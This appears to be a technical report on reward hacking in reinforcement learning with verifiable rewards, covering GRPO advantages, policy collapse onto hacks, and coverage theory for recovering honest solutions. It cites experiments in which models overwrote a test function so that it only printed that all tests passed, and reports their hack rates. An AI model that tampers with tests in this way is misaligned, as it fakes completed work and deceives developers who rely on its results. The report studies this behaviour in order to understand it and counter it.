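# Coverage conditions for learning honest task solutions after a policy collapses into reward hacking

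## Honest solutions, hacks and the meaning of coverage

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, an outside process scores it, and updates to the model's parameters make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly to improve the model's mathematics and programming. If a loophole in the scoring lets some kind of answer score well without doing the task, training makes that kind of answer more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. In severe cases, real solutions almost disappear from the model's output, and more training may not bring them back, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers the model produces during training. Theorists use the word *coverage* for how readily a model produces the answers it would need to learn from.

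### How a verifier's reward trains a model

This report concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and writes a response. An automated check, called the verifier, then assigns a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The verifier may compare the final answer with a known one or run the model's code against tests. For each prompt, the model gives a probability distribution over possible responses, called the policy. The base model is the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses the quantity that training maximises as the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over prompts.

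One of the best-known algorithms for the job is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the current policy (64 per question in the original work) and has each one scored. It then computes every response's *advantage*, meaning its reward relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

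An update raises the probability of the words in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The original GRPO algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, typically an earlier copy of the same model. PPO, an older method, needed a second model to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

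With rewards of 0 and 1 the advantages depend only on how many responses in the group passed. An accepted response gets the square root of the number rejected divided by the number accepted, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows. For a group of eight this gives:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none present | 0 |
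| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A rare success gets a large weight when it occurs, while a group whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing, whether it consists of eight successes or eight failures. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so GRPO can only learn from prompts on which some responses pass and others fail. Zhou (2026) adds in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that eight failures leave the prompt without a signal rather than pushing the model towards failing. Updates from other prompts still change the parameters that all prompts share.

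Some versions of the algorithm subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses this form because the standardised advantage of a success grows without limit as successes become rarer. Without the division, a single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. A group whose rewards are all the same gives no learning signal in either version.

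### Three classes of response

A verifier is a proxy for what the developer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance under the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to compression. A verifier maps many different behaviours to a single score, so a sound proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score.

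Responses to any prompt fall into three classes. An *honest solution* does the intended task, and the verifier accepts it. A *hack* fails the intended task, but the verifier accepts it anyway. Everything else is a *rejected answer*. Moya and colleagues use the same partition but assume for simplicity that the verifier never rejects correct work. Here, correct work that the verifier rejects counts as a rejected answer because it earns no reward.

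A coding experiment shows all three. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on LeetCode programming problems, rewarding them with 0.5 for code that compiles and a further 3 for passing every test. They deliberately let the model's code overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that runs the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so. An honest solution here is a correct function, which earns 3.5. Late in training, one model answered a problem with a function named `minSwaps` that returned −1 if a string had unequal numbers of zeros and ones, and 0 otherwise, whatever their order. It then added a new `run_tests()` that only printed that all tests had passed, and this hack also earned 3.5. Early in training, the models had rewritten the tests but included checks that their own wrong solutions failed, so they earned only the 0.5 for compiling. Such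 failed hacks count as rejected answers because training depends on the reward a response gets.

A response can both solve the problem and tamper with the tests, so the line between an honest solution and a hack needs a careful definition. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines it with two rewards. The model must reach a target number by arithmetic on a given set of numbers, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. The visible reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The hidden reward, which is never used in training, is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target. A response is a hack if its visible reward is 1 and its hidden reward is 0, so tampering alongside a correct answer does not count.

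Training itself cannot distinguish honest solutions from hacks. In Moya and colleagues' notation, the objective is the total probability of acceptance, which is the probability of a correct response plus that of a hack, so moving probability from one to the other leaves it unchanged. Distinguishing them requires what they call an *audit*, a trusted check that reveals whether an accepted response is honest. The hidden reward in *Countdown-Code* amounts to a perfect audit that needs no extra work, which tasks more complex than small arithmetic puzzles usually lack.

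### Collapse, and whether the loophole is still open

A policy has *collapsed* when nearly all of its probability lies on hacks. After training with the overwritable test function as a loophole, Wu and Tang's version of Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time on test problems and their Llama-3.2-3B 78.9% of the time, so Phi-4-mini collapsed, while the Llama model hacked heavily but did not collapse. With the loophole removed, the two solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without the loophole from the start.

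A loophole does not always lead to collapse. Of eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the arithmetic. When the researchers first fine-tuned the resistant models on some 15,600 example solutions, about 1.2% of which happened to be hacks, several of them learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96.3% when it always chose its most likely next word, but 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. GRPO learns from random samples, so the lower figure is more relevant, and hack rates from deterministic output can make a collapse look more complete than it is.

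Other work uses the milder criterion of onset. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems and marked the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. A policy at that threshold may still produce many honest solutions, so results about onset do not apply to collapse without further argument.

What a collapsed policy can learn depends heavily on whether hacks still receive reward. The loophole is *open* if a hack still receives full reward, and *closed* if the developer has repaired the reward so that a hack receives none. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven hacks and one honest solution. With the loophole open, all eight receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the honest solution has no effect. If a rejected answer replaces one of the hacks, the seven accepted responses, including the honest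 one, each get an advantage of +0.38. With the loophole closed, the honest solution in the original group gets +2.65 and each hack gets −0.38.

Wu and Tang's runs without the loophole are their closest test of closing one, but the reward in those runs was sound from the start. Closing the loophole after a collapse is a harder case, because training then starts from a policy that has already moved its probability onto hacks.

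### Response coverage and pass@k

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how readily a policy finds good answers by its *response coverage*. Write $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ for the set of responses to prompt $x$ that earn the highest possible reward. Then

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

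The fraction inside the brackets is the expected number of samples needed to get an optimal response to one prompt, and the formula averages this number over prompts. Smaller values are better, and the best possible value is 1, which means the first sample is always optimal.

The definition judges whether a response is optimal by its reward, regardless of whether it is honest. When a loophole is open, hacks are optimal responses, so a fully collapsed policy has a response coverage of almost exactly 1, the best possible value. Huang and colleagues do not discuss hacking, so applying their measure to it is an inference. It requires choosing to count only the honest solutions as optimal, as they would be under a repaired reward. If honest solutions have probability $p_x$ on prompt $x$, the relevant coverage is the average of $1/p_x$.

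Response coverage averages the reciprocals of success rates, so the prompts a policy rarely solves dominate it. Suppose a policy solves half of its prompts 50% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time. Its mean success rate is about 25%, but its response coverage is about 5,000, nearly all of it from the hard half. A single prompt with $p_x = 0$ makes the coverage infinite. For the same reason, the 1.2% that Phi-4-mini still solved after its collapse is not enough to tell how hard recovery would be. The model could have had the same small chance on every problem, or it could have solved a few easy problems and had almost no chance on many others.

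Experimenters more often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the metric to the paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. For a prompt with success probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The usual way to estimate pass@k is to draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes at least one of the $c$. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists unless $n$ is at least $k$, so measuring success at large $k$ takes many samples. Zhou, for example, draws 256 per problem. If $p$ were 0.0001, 256 samples would contain no correct response about 97.5% of the time, so a measured pass@256 of zero would barely help distinguish a rare ability from an absent one. The samples also have to be scored by a trusted check,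 because a collapsed policy passes nearly everything on the first try while the loophole is open.

### Why best-of-N needs about C/ε draws

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to turn coverage into performance: draw $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward. With a sound reward it fails on a prompt only if none of the $N$ draws is optimal, which has probability $(1-p_x)^N$. This is at most $e^{-Np_x}$, and since $e^{-u}$ never exceeds $1/u$ for positive $u$, it is also at most $1/(Np_x)$. Averaging over prompts gives the bound that Huang and colleagues state:

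$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(1-p_x)^N\right] \le \frac{\mathcal{C}}{N}$$

To keep failures below a tolerated rate $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to draw $N = \mathcal{C}/\varepsilon$ responses per prompt.

For a single prompt, this bound is loose. The failure probability falls exponentially with the number of draws, so about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/p$ draws are enough. With $p = 0.0001$ and a tolerated failure rate of 1%, that is about 46,000 draws, whereas the bound gives a million. The gap comes from averaging over prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) points out that the hardest prompts govern average pass@k at large $k$, and a small example shows how they can push the required number of draws towards the bound. If 97.3% of prompts are trivial and the other 2.7% have a success probability of one in 370,000, the coverage is again about 10,000, but reducing the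 average failure rate to 1% now takes roughly 370,000 draws per prompt. Someone who knows only the coverage has to allow for cases like this, and so needs on the order of $\mathcal{C}/\varepsilon$ draws.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N. They use a finer measure of coverage, the probability that a response drawn from a target policy is at least $N$ times as likely under that policy as under the model. With about $N$ draws, best-of-N falls short of the target policy by an amount on the order of this probability. Reinforcement learning theory uses the term concentrability for bounds on how much more often a target policy produces a response than the response appears in the data.

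Two things limit how far this carries over to a hacking policy in training. First, best-of-N always samples from the same model, whereas training samples from a policy that keeps changing. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that the current policy's coverage governs progress, and they prove that it can become far worse than the base model's even while reward rises. Second, the reward can be wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-N with an imperfect reward model and shows that a large $N$ can make results worse, because more draws give more chances to pick a response that the reward overrates. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell. In the simpler case of a collapsed policy with an open loophole, all $N$ responses tie at full reward, so a random choice among them is honest with probability $p$,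 whatever the value of $N$.

### A policy with one honest solution in ten thousand

To compare the remedies, suppose that on some prompt a collapsed policy produces an honest solution with probability $p = 0.0001$ and a hack the rest of the time, with no rejected answers. Its response coverage over honest solutions is 10,000.

If the developer has closed the loophole, hacks earn zero reward, and a GRPO group provides a learning signal only if it contains both an honest solution and a hack. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of such a mixed group as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size and $p$ is the probability that a sample is honest. This is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. With $G = 8$ and $p = 0.01\%$, it is about 0.08%, or one group in 1,250. The other groups provide no signal because all eight samples are hacks and earn the same reward.

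Larger groups don't reduce the number of responses needed to find an honest solution. A group of 64 contains an honest solution 0.64% of the time, or once in about 157 groups, which is still around 10,000 responses. *sGPO* (2026) gives $1/p$ as the group size at which the expected number of successes is one, which here is also 10,000.

Deng and colleagues' 325 runs produced about 19.3 million responses, or roughly 59,000 per run. If a run of that size drew all its samples from a policy like this one, it would produce about six honest solutions, or one every 39 steps. Whether six large advantages would be enough to reverse the collapse depends on how the other updates change $p$ in the meantime. If the loophole were still open, all six would get zero advantage, because every response in their groups would earn full reward.

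A developer could still try to change three things: the probability $p$ itself, the reward that hacks and honest solutions earn, and the *sampling policy*, which is the distribution that generates the training responses and need not be the collapsed policy. What must be true of each for $p$ to rise again?

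## What coverage conditions require in reinforcement learning theory

Theorists compare the distribution of outputs a good policy would produce with the distribution the learner sees. In the running example, the good policy can be the collapsed policy restricted to its honest solutions, with their relative proportions unchanged. Every honest solution is then 1/0.0001 = 10,000 times as likely under the good policy as in data from the collapsed one. For a base model that solves the same prompt 5% of the time, the same construction gives a ratio of 20. No other policy that produces only honest solutions has a smaller maximum ratio, because the total probability of honest solutions in the data is only 0.0001 for the collapsed policy and 0.05 for the base model.

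The classical conditions differ in which policies the data have to cover, and in what counts as the data.

| Condition | What needs covering | What has to cover it | Kind of algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-policy concentrability | every policy in a class | the dataset | offline, without special caution |
| Single-policy concentrability | one optimal policy | the dataset | offline and pessimistic |
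| Distribution mismatch coefficient | the states an optimal policy visits | the states where training starts | policy gradient |
| Coverability | every policy in a class | the best dataset anyone could design | online and optimistic |

Most of this theory concerns sequences of decisions. A learner in some *state* takes an *action*, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state can be the prompt plus the text so far, and the action can be the next token (a word or piece of a word). The whole response can also be treated as a single action, which makes the task a bandit problem. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, while online methods collect their own data as they learn. RLVR is online, but the coverage conditions for offline methods still describe how useful a given batch of responses is.

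### Covering every policy, or only a good one

Write $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ for the probability of the same pair in the data. All-policy concentrability is the largest ratio that any policy in a class $\Pi$ can reach:

$$C_{\text{all}}(\mu) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_{h,s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

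Munos and Szepesvári used a condition of this kind in 2008 to analyse fitted value iteration, which repeatedly fits an estimate of the future reward from each state. Fitted Q-Iteration is a closely related offline method that fits an estimate for each action in each state. According to *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022), it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\text{all}}$, the number of steps and $1/\varepsilon$. It also needs *completeness*, meaning that the class of functions it fits can represent the target of every refit. This bound depends on $C_{\text{all}}$ because the fit is accurate only on average over the data. If a policy visits some pair $C$ times as often as the data do, its error can be up to $C$ times the average.

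This is impractical for whole responses. If there are $M$ possible responses, at least one of them has a probability of $1/M$ or less in the data, and a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of at least $M$. With 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $M$ is about $10^{470}$. The base model therefore fails the condition, just as the collapsed policy does. In the running example, the coefficient is infinite because the collapsed policy never produces a rejected answer. It falls to 10,000 only if $\Pi$ contains just two policies, the all-honest one and the all-hack one. Some offline methods can take advantage of such a small class, but Fitted Q-Iteration needs coverage of every admissible policy.

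An offline learner can succeed with much less coverage if it lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce. A *pessimistic* method estimates each action's reward, subtracts a margin that is wider for actions with fewer samples, and picks the action with the highest result. The margin helps it avoid actions that look good only because of a few lucky samples. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the method's loss depends on how far it underestimates the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. Single-policy concentrability, written $C^\star$, is the ratio above with $\pi$ fixed at an optimal policy $\pi^\star$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it through the bandit case, where the optimal policy always takes one best action and $C^\star$ is 1 divided by that action's probability in the data.

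A typical guarantee comes from *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). With $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ steps of data in all, the learned policy's loss is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{H^6\, S\, C^\star\, \iota^3}{T}}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. The number of actions enters only through the logarithm, which is how the method escapes the $10^{470}$. The dependence on $C^\star$ is also the best possible in general: *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a lower bound that grows as the square root of $C^\star$ over the sample size, and a pessimistic method that matches it up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed accuracy, then, the data requirement is proportional to $C^\star$. If the loophole is closed, a learner with data from the collapsed policy would need about 500 times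 as many samples as one with data from the base model.

The true gap could be wider. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows for bandits with prompts that the error falls as $1/N$ when $N$ samples come from a nearly optimal policy, but only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in the usual case. Neither policy in the example is close to optimal, and the collapsed one is about as far from optimal as a policy can be. Pessimism also does not help find solutions missing from the dataset. A batch of 1,000 responses from the collapsed policy has a 90% chance of containing no honest solution, and pessimism does not push the learner toward responses outside the batch.

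### The mismatch coefficient in policy gradient theory

PPO and GRPO are policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Their theory uses a ratio between states alone. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define the distribution mismatch coefficient as

$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

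where $d^{\pi^\star}(s)$ is roughly the fraction of time an optimal policy spends in state $s$, and $\mu$ is now the distribution of states from which training starts. Kakade and Langford had used the same ratio in 2002 to analyse conservative policy iteration, which changes the policy only slightly at each round. Its eventual loss is proportional to $D_\infty$ times the average error in its value estimates. Since $D_\infty$ concerns only an optimal policy, it is never larger than the corresponding all-policy ratio.

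For a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, Agarwal and colleagues prove that projected gradient ascent gets within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in a number of steps proportional to $D_\infty^2/\varepsilon^2$, times factors that depend on the size of the problem. They also prove that methods using only the plain gradient cannot avoid some dependence of this kind, even when the gradient is exact.

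In the running example, $D_\infty$ depends on the choice of state. If the whole response is one action, the only state is the prompt, where training starts, so $D_\infty$ is 1 for both the collapsed policy and the base model. If each token is an action, every response still starts from the bare prompt, so $\mu$ gives no probability to the later states of an honest solution. The coefficient is then infinite. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that it is finite only if $\mu$ gives some probability to every state in the numerator. To get the familiar numbers, training has to start from partial responses that the policy itself wrote. Partial solutions that lead only to honest endings then have a ratio of 10,000 for the collapsed policy and 20 for the base model. The upper bound squares these ratios, so it allows up to 250,000 times as many steps for the collapsed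 policy as for the base model.

A coefficient of 1 for whole responses hardly means that learning is easy. It leaves out the policy's probability of the right *action*, which is the quantity that collapse destroys. Huang and colleagues discuss a bound that includes it:

$$J^\star - J(\pi_t) \le c \cdot \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \cdot \lVert \nabla J(\pi_t) \rVert$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, $J^\star$ its maximum and $\nabla J$ its gradient. If the ratio is large, the gradient can be tiny while the policy is still far from optimal. One example is a prompt with one honest solution and one hack, each with its own parameter. With the loophole closed, the expected reward is $p$, the shortfall is $1-p$, and the derivative with respect to the honest solution's parameter is $p(1-p)$. The shortfall divided by the derivative is $1/p$, which is 10,000 for the collapsed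 policy and 20 for the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that the ratio can grow exponentially during training.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how much each parameter changes the policy, has a bound that does not depend on $D_\infty$ in the same setting. It needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. In the two-response example with a step size of 1, every exact step multiplies the odds of an honest solution by about 2.7, so reaching even odds takes about nine steps from the collapsed policy and three from the base model. However, the theorem only bounds the number of optimisation steps, and computing an exact gradient requires knowing the reward of every response. A learner that starts from the collapsed policy and has to sample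 still needs about 10,000 draws before it sees its first honest solution, so sampling may take more work than optimisation.

### Coverability when the learner collects its own data

An online learner can change its data, so the data it has now may matter less than the data it could get. Xie and colleagues define coverability as the best all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

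$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_{h,s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

The learner does not need to know which distribution achieves the minimum. If completeness holds, an existing algorithm called GOLF provably loses at most about $H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$ in reward per round on average over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. GOLF keeps a set of value estimates that fit the data so far and always acts on the most optimistic one. It earns a high reward if that estimate is right, and otherwise uses the new data to rule the estimate out. Low coverability limits how often GOLF can act on a wrong estimate, because the policies in the class overlap so much that the learner soon runs out of unfamiliar states and actions.

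If the class contains only the all-honest and all-hack policies, coverability is 2, because an even mixture gives each policy a ratio of 2. If the class contains every policy over whole responses, coverability equals the number of possible responses. Collapse changes neither value, because the definition does not involve the learner's current policy. This suggests that an optimistic learner with a suitable function class could avoid the factor of 10,000 when recovering from a collapse. Ordinary GRPO has no such guarantee, because it samples from its own policy and has no mechanism for seeking out unfamiliar responses.

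Weaker versions of the condition are not enough for efficient online learning. Single-policy concentrability, which requires data that cover one optimal policy, is enough for pessimistic offline learning. But every problem has such data, because the optimal policy's own behaviour has a ratio of exactly 1, so their existence does not indicate how hard that policy is to find. Xie and colleagues also consider a condition that compares average prediction errors instead of probabilities. It is enough for offline learning, but they construct problems that satisfy it where every online algorithm needs exponentially many attempts.

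Coverability is sufficient but not necessary. If similar responses earn similar rewards, a learner can infer the value of responses it has never tried, however many there are.

### Coverage limits running time more than data

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study whether the pretrained model's coverage still matters for such a learner. They distinguish the number of responses an algorithm submits for scoring from the number it draws from the model. They use simple policies in which $d$ numerical features of a response determine how far training raises or lowers its probability.

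The target is the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It has the form $\pi^\star_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and the coverage coefficient is its largest ratio to the reference:

$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

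Coverage is not needed to limit the number of scored responses. XPO, an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to its training objective, needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scored responses, whatever the value of $C_{\text{seq}}$. However, nobody knows how to carry out its optimisation step efficiently.

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples an algorithm must draw. If $d$ is large enough, any algorithm that has fewer than an eighth of all possible responses scored must, on some problems, draw on the order of $C_{\text{seq}}$ samples, up to a ceiling exponential in $1/\beta$. Their construction hides a single good response that the reference rarely produces. The learner can either search for parameters that make this response likely, which takes time exponential in $d$, or keep sampling from the reference until the response appears. The bound holds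 even if the learner may sample from any policy in the class. It is a worst-case result, so a particular task may have structure that makes the search easier.

Applying this to hacking is an inference, since Foster and colleagues have a pretrained model in mind and do not consider a collapsed one. The reference could be either policy in the running example. With rewards of 1 for honest solutions and 0 for hacks, the formula gives:

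| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Collapsed reference: target's honest share | Ratio | Base reference: target's honest share | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 6,900 | 99.9% | 20 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 10,000 | nearly 100% | 20 |

The coefficient can be misleading on its own. In the first row, the ratio for the collapsed reference is small because the target policy itself hardly ever solves the task.

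Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to both limits. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference but obtains rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of pairs already scored. The number of draws grows in proportion to $C_{\text{seq}}$, but the number of scored responses does not depend on it. This could matter for hacking if the reward came from an expensive audit, because the developer could in principle draw tens of thousands of responses and audit only a small, varied subset. However, the guarantee relies on the simple feature model, and no one has proved it for a full neural network.

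They also show, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no algorithm can be efficient in both data and computation if it explores only by sampling from policies in the trained class, as XPO does. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering samples after drawing them.

### Sequence-level and token-level coverage

$C_{\text{seq}}$ compares complete responses. Foster and colleagues also define a token-level version, the largest ratio at any single step:

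$$C_{\text{tok}} = \max_{h,\,x,\,a_{1:h}} \frac{\pi^\star_\beta(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid x, a_{1:h-1})}$$

The token ratios along a response multiply to give the sequence ratio, so $C_{\text{tok}}$ can be at most 2 while $C_{\text{seq}}$ is at least $2^H$ for a response of $H$ tokens. In the running example, the ratios along any honest solution multiply to 10,000. If 14 tokens shared the difficulty equally, each would have a ratio of about 1.9. But if the policy goes wrong at a single token, such as the one where it starts either to solve the problem or to overwrite the tests, that token has a ratio of 10,000 and measuring coverage per token has no advantage. Determining which case a collapsed policy resembles requires measurement.

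A learner can benefit from good token-level coverage only if it works on pieces of a response instead of drawing complete responses until one succeeds. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that does this with a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\text{tok}}$. It restarts generation from partial responses and works backwards from the last step, fitting a policy for each step. The algorithm requires an extra assumption, that the optimal policy has the same simple form at every token, which does not follow from its having that form for whole responses. They call the result a proof of concept. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

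### The coverage profile and cross-entropy

A maximum ratio is a blunt measure, since a single response that the model never produces makes it infinite. The finer measure that Chen and colleagues use for best-of-N sampling is the *coverage profile*:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of the target policy's responses to which the model $\hat\pi$ assigns a probability at least $N$ times lower than the target policy does. For the all-honest policy in the running example, the collapsed policy's profile is 1 up to $N = 10{,}000$ and 0 beyond, while the base model's drops to 0 just after $N = 20$. By Chen and colleagues' sufficiency theorem, about 92,000 draws from the collapsed policy, or 184 from the base model, are enough for a failure rate of 1%. They also prove that good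 coverage is necessary, but only in the sense that if the profile is poor at $2N$, best-of-N falls short on some reward function, which need not be the developer's.

Developers usually track pretraining by its cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text it should predict. Up to a constant, this is the average log of the ratio in the formula above. The profile is the tail of that log ratio, and best-of-N depends on the tail. An average over long responses can hide a large change in the tail. For example, the log-probability of an honest solution falls by $\ln 500$, or about 6.2, between the base model and the collapsed policy. Over a 500-token solution, that is 0.012 per token, which a developer could easily miss in a loss curve.

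The average log-ratio $D$ can also overstate how poor coverage is. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a rare type, and none of a model's 500 training examples is of that type. If the model gives that type a probability of zero, its expected loss is infinite, yet best-of-N loses at most 0.1% of its success rate. Loss summed over a whole response also tends to grow with length. Chen and colleagues show that roughly $e^{D/\varepsilon}$ draws are sufficient, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated failure rate. With $D = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, this comes to $5 \times 10^{21}$ draws, far too many to be useful as a prediction.

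Chen and colleagues tested the difference by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, 90% of the fine-tuning problems followed one rule for choosing among valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Cross-entropy kept improving throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model fitted the majority rule at the expense of the minority. At large $N$, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the average log-ratio did. This is a toy task, but the mechanism closely resembles collapse, because the model improves its average by giving up on a rare kind of answer. It is less certain that the profile predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning equally well. Chen and colleagues prove their results for best-of-N, and write that the minimal conditions for reinforcement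 learning are unclear.

For tasks where only the final answer counts, they suggest a weaker, *answer-level* profile that compares the probabilities of answers instead of full responses:

$$\mathrm{Cov}^{\text{ans}}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y_{\text{ans}} \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y_{\text{ans}} \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The answer-level profile is never larger than the full profile. A model may rarely write any particular derivation and still often reach the right number, because many derivations lead to it. Relying on the answer-level profile is risky where hacking is possible, because a model that copies a leaked answer has excellent answer-level coverage whether or not it can solve the problem.

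### What the theorems assume about the reward

All of these results define success by the reward. Foster and colleagues allow noisy rewards but require each response's average observed reward to equal its true reward. Xie and colleagues measure loss in the same reward the learner observes. In the results above, Agarwal and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the learner has the exact gradient.

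A loophole violates this assumption, and more data cannot fix the problem because a verifier that always accepts a hack makes errors that don't average out. While the loophole is open, hacks count as optimal, so the theorems still hold but guarantee only a policy that earns full reward, which the developer already has. The figures of 10,000 and 20 describe the difficulty of learning only after the loophole is closed.

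Suppose the verifier is only partly repaired and catches each hack 10% of the time, independently on each draw. A hack's average reward is then 0.9, so honest solutions are optimal again and the theorems apply. But a policy that only hacks is within 0.1 of optimal, so a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can hold even if the policy never recovers. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ must therefore be smaller than the gap between honest and hacked rewards. Where the data requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, shrinking that gap from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the requirement by 100.

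## How training drives honest solutions toward zero probability

The running example begins with a policy that has collapsed to one honest solution in ten thousand. A base model that solves the same prompt 5% of the time can reach that state through ordinary training, even if no update penalises an honest solution. A short calculation shows how this happens and how long recovery takes.

### Each response moves at its probability times its advantage

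The simplest model of a policy gives every response $i$ its own adjustable score $\theta_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Let $r_i$ be the reward of response $i$ and $J = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$ the average reward. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $\pi_i(r_i - J)$, so if training follows the exact gradient in very small steps,

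$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Time $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The bracket is the response's advantage, as GRPO computes it before dividing by the standard deviation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this rule. The factor $\pi_i$ makes rare responses slow to change, however good they are.

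The log of the ratio between two responses' probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Subtracting the rates at which the two logits change therefore shows which response is becoming more likely relative to the other.

### An open loophole favours whichever accepted response leads

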